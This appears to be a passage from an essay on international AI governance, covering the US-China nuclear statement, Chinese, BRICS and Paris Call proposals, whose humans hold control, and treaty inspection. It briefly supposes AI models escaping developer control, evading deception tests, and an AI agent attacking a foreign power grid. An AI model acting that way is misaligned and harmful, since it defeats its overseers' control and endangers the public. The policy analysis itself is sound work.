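Rivals have agreed on one narrow point, that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed this when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022. Russia was not a party to either commitment.

The statement works better than a general promise of human control because it covers a single, named decision. It also required little of either side, since no president wants software to start a nuclear war on its own. But it does not cover the advice behind that decision. If an AI system warned a president that missiles would land in ten minutes, and there was no time to check, the president would still make the choice, but the warning would largely determine it.

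The two governments also provided no means of checking the promise, and neither could easily inspect the other's command software. The statement is useful mainly because it shows they can discuss the subject at all. *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* (Yang, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the head of the UN's disarmament research institute was still urging them to hold a practical dialogue on military AI. Russia and China do have such a dialogue. Their diplomats held consultations in Moscow in November 2025 and reported a high level of mutual understanding, according to TASS's *Russia, China hold consultations on military applications of AI*.

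### Proposals for advanced AI

No treaty on advanced AI is under negotiation, but several governments and organisations have proposed ways of governing it.

China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025. It makes the UN the main channel for cooperation and calls for common methods of testing and risk assessment, shared information about threats, and help for developing countries with infrastructure and skills. Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at the same time, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. The plan deals more with access to AI than with limits on it, which makes it attractive to countries that worry about being left behind but offers little to a government that wants a cap on the most dangerous systems.

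The BRICS group, which includes Brazil, Russia, India and China, issued a statement on AI governance the same month. It also gives the UN the central role and stresses national sovereignty and poorer countries' right to develop. This is Russia and China's clearest joint position, and its most important word is sovereignty. A state that insists on its sovereignty over AI will probably be slow to admit foreign inspectors to its data centres.

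Russia's position is consistent with that. In a message to the 2023 Moscow conference, Lavrov called for a common regulatory environment and for cooperation based on equality and mutual consideration of interests. He also wanted to keep new technology from undermining the foundations of society and the state. Vladimir Putin said the same year that banning AI was impossible, because others would develop it and Russia would fall behind. Russia has no model among the world's best, so a limit on the most capable systems might suit it by slowing the leaders. But Russia might also suspect that such a limit would make its inferior position permanent.

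Mainly Western governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories were six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Call commits some leading developers to a public promise, but a treaty on advanced AI would achieve little without the United States and China.

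Two weeks later, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The weapons talks had ended two days earlier with two more years of drafting ahead. The one-year deadline looks optimistic unless the framework is voluntary.

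| Text | Who accepted it | Main content | Binding? | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles on autonomous weapons (2019) | CCW parties, including Russia, China and the US | Humans stay accountable | No | None |
| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | 193 states | No legal personality for AI | No | States monitor themselves, with UNESCO's help |
| Nuclear statement (2024) | US and China | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | No | None |
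| BRICS statement (2025) | BRICS members, including Russia and China | UN-centred governance and sovereignty | No | None |
| Paris Call (2026) | Six countries and ten companies | Testing and incident alerts | No | Outside testing "where appropriate" |
| CCW mandate (2026) | 128 states | Draft an instrument on autonomous weapons | Undecided | Undecided |

### How far shared wording helps

Supporters of building on the existing texts can point to two advantages. A treaty has to impose its duties on somebody, and states already agree that this will be people, companies and governments, so drafters could copy a sentence from the UNESCO Recommendation and spend their time on other questions. The agreement would also help if an AI agent from one country broke into a power company in another, because the first country could not easily excuse itself by arguing that the agent was an independent person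 for whom nobody had to answer.

But treaties on missiles, mines and poison gas also rested on the premise that the weapons were tools, and so did many attempts at treaties that failed. Agreement on this premise therefore can't explain why some negotiations succeed and others fail. In negotiations on AI, it only avoids a dispute about moral agency that never arose over other weapons.

### Which humans are in control?

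A more serious objection to relying on the shared wording is that "human control" can mean control by the user, the company or the state. Suppose a hospital in Almaty diagnoses patients with a model that an American company runs on servers in Virginia. The hospital can stop using it, the company can switch it off for everyone, and the US government might order the company to cut off foreign customers. Humans are in control in all three cases, but if the government gives that order, the hospital's doctors lose control of a system their patients depend on.

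National documents differ on who should control AI. China's norms focus on control by the user and the supplier, while Russia's AI law puts more emphasis on control by the nation. The UNESCO Recommendation covers all of them because it defines human oversight to include "inclusive public oversight" as well as oversight by individuals. That breadth made it easier for 193 states to adopt the text, but it would be a problem in a treaty, which has to specify whose orders to follow.

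State control of AI can also be dangerous. A government that uses AI to track its opponents threatens them even though the system is under human control. A treaty that required only human control would not restrain such a government, and might give it an argument for taking over private AI companies.

Negotiators could avoid part of this problem by describing what people must be able to do, without specifying which people. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. A similar rule for advanced AI might forbid running a model unless somebody can cut off its access to computers and money within an hour, whatever the model does. Companies and governments could both comply. The rule would address the danger of models escaping control but leave the struggle between users,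 companies and states unresolved.

### Trust and inspection

Others think that status and control are irrelevant, because a treaty depends on whether rivals can trust each other to keep it. As a rough illustration, suppose a government doesn't want to cheat but fears that its rival will. It values mutual restraint at 4, a race in which nobody holds back at 0, and holding back alone at −10. If *p* is the probability that the rival complies, restraint is worth 4*p* − 10(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is more than 10/14, or about 71%. Inspection can raise *p*, but agreement that AI is a tool does not, since a rival that regards AI as a tool may be even more eager to have a better one.

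AI makes inspection difficult. Under New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals, each side could inspect the other up to 18 times a year and count warheads. An inspector who visits a drone unit may see an operator approving every strike, but the army can remove that step the next morning with a software update that doesn't change how the drone looks.

A limit on the size of training runs would be easier to check than a promise to keep models under human control. Training a leading model takes large data centres, which use a great deal of electricity and specialised chips, so inspectors would have something physical to look for. To check human control, they would have to run the models, examine how companies supervise them and try to shut them down, and the companies and armies concerned would regard much of this as secret. Russia's resistance to UNESCO's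 mild assessment methods suggests that it might resist such inspections too.

This view explains the failure in Geneva better than the others, but it goes too far if it means that wording never matters. The United States and China made their nuclear statement without inspections because neither wanted to do what the statement ruled out. Wording also determines what inspectors may ask to see. Agreement that AI is a tool matters less than rivalry and verification, which probably determine whether the major powers will sign a treaty on advanced AI, and less than the dispute over who holds control, which will determine what a signed treaty does.

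### If one state recognised a machine's interests

That could change if the agreement broke down. Japan's reservation at UNESCO shows that at least one government wanted to keep the question open. A state might one day conclude that some AI systems can suffer. It could then protect them, as many states protect animals, without giving them legal personality, and still comply with the wording of the UNESCO Recommendation.

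The most obvious conflict would be over shutdown. Suppose a treaty required states to delete any model that had tried to escape its developer's control, but one member's law treated deletion as killing. The members could probably compromise by stopping the model and storing its files under guard, since a model can't break into anything while it isn't running. But someone could still steal a copy, and the state with the protective law might later want to run the model again.

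Inspection would be harder to agree on. A state that recognised the model's interests might limit intrusive tests for deception, perhaps out of sincere concern for the model. Its rivals would suspect it of using this concern as an excuse to keep inspectors out, and they would have no way of telling whether it was sincere. A treaty could reduce this problem by listing in advance the tests that every member must allow.

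On the economic side, the European Union set a precedent in 2009 when it banned most seal products because of public concern about how hunters killed the animals. Canada and Norway challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization, which in 2014 accepted public morals as a legitimate reason for the ban but faulted some of its exceptions. A state that objected to how foreign companies treated their models might similarly refuse to import services based on them. If it had a large market, developers elsewhere might change their practices even if their own governments recognised no machine interests.

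Legal personality would be more disruptive than protection. Under international law, a state is normally responsible for its own officials and for people it directs or controls, but not for everything that private persons do. If a state made an AI agent a person in its domestic law and the agent then attacked a foreign power grid, the state could try to deny responsibility, as it might for a private hacker. The other members could prevent this with a clause making each state answer for AI systems that run on its territory, whatever status its own law gives them, so they would not need to agree on what AI is.
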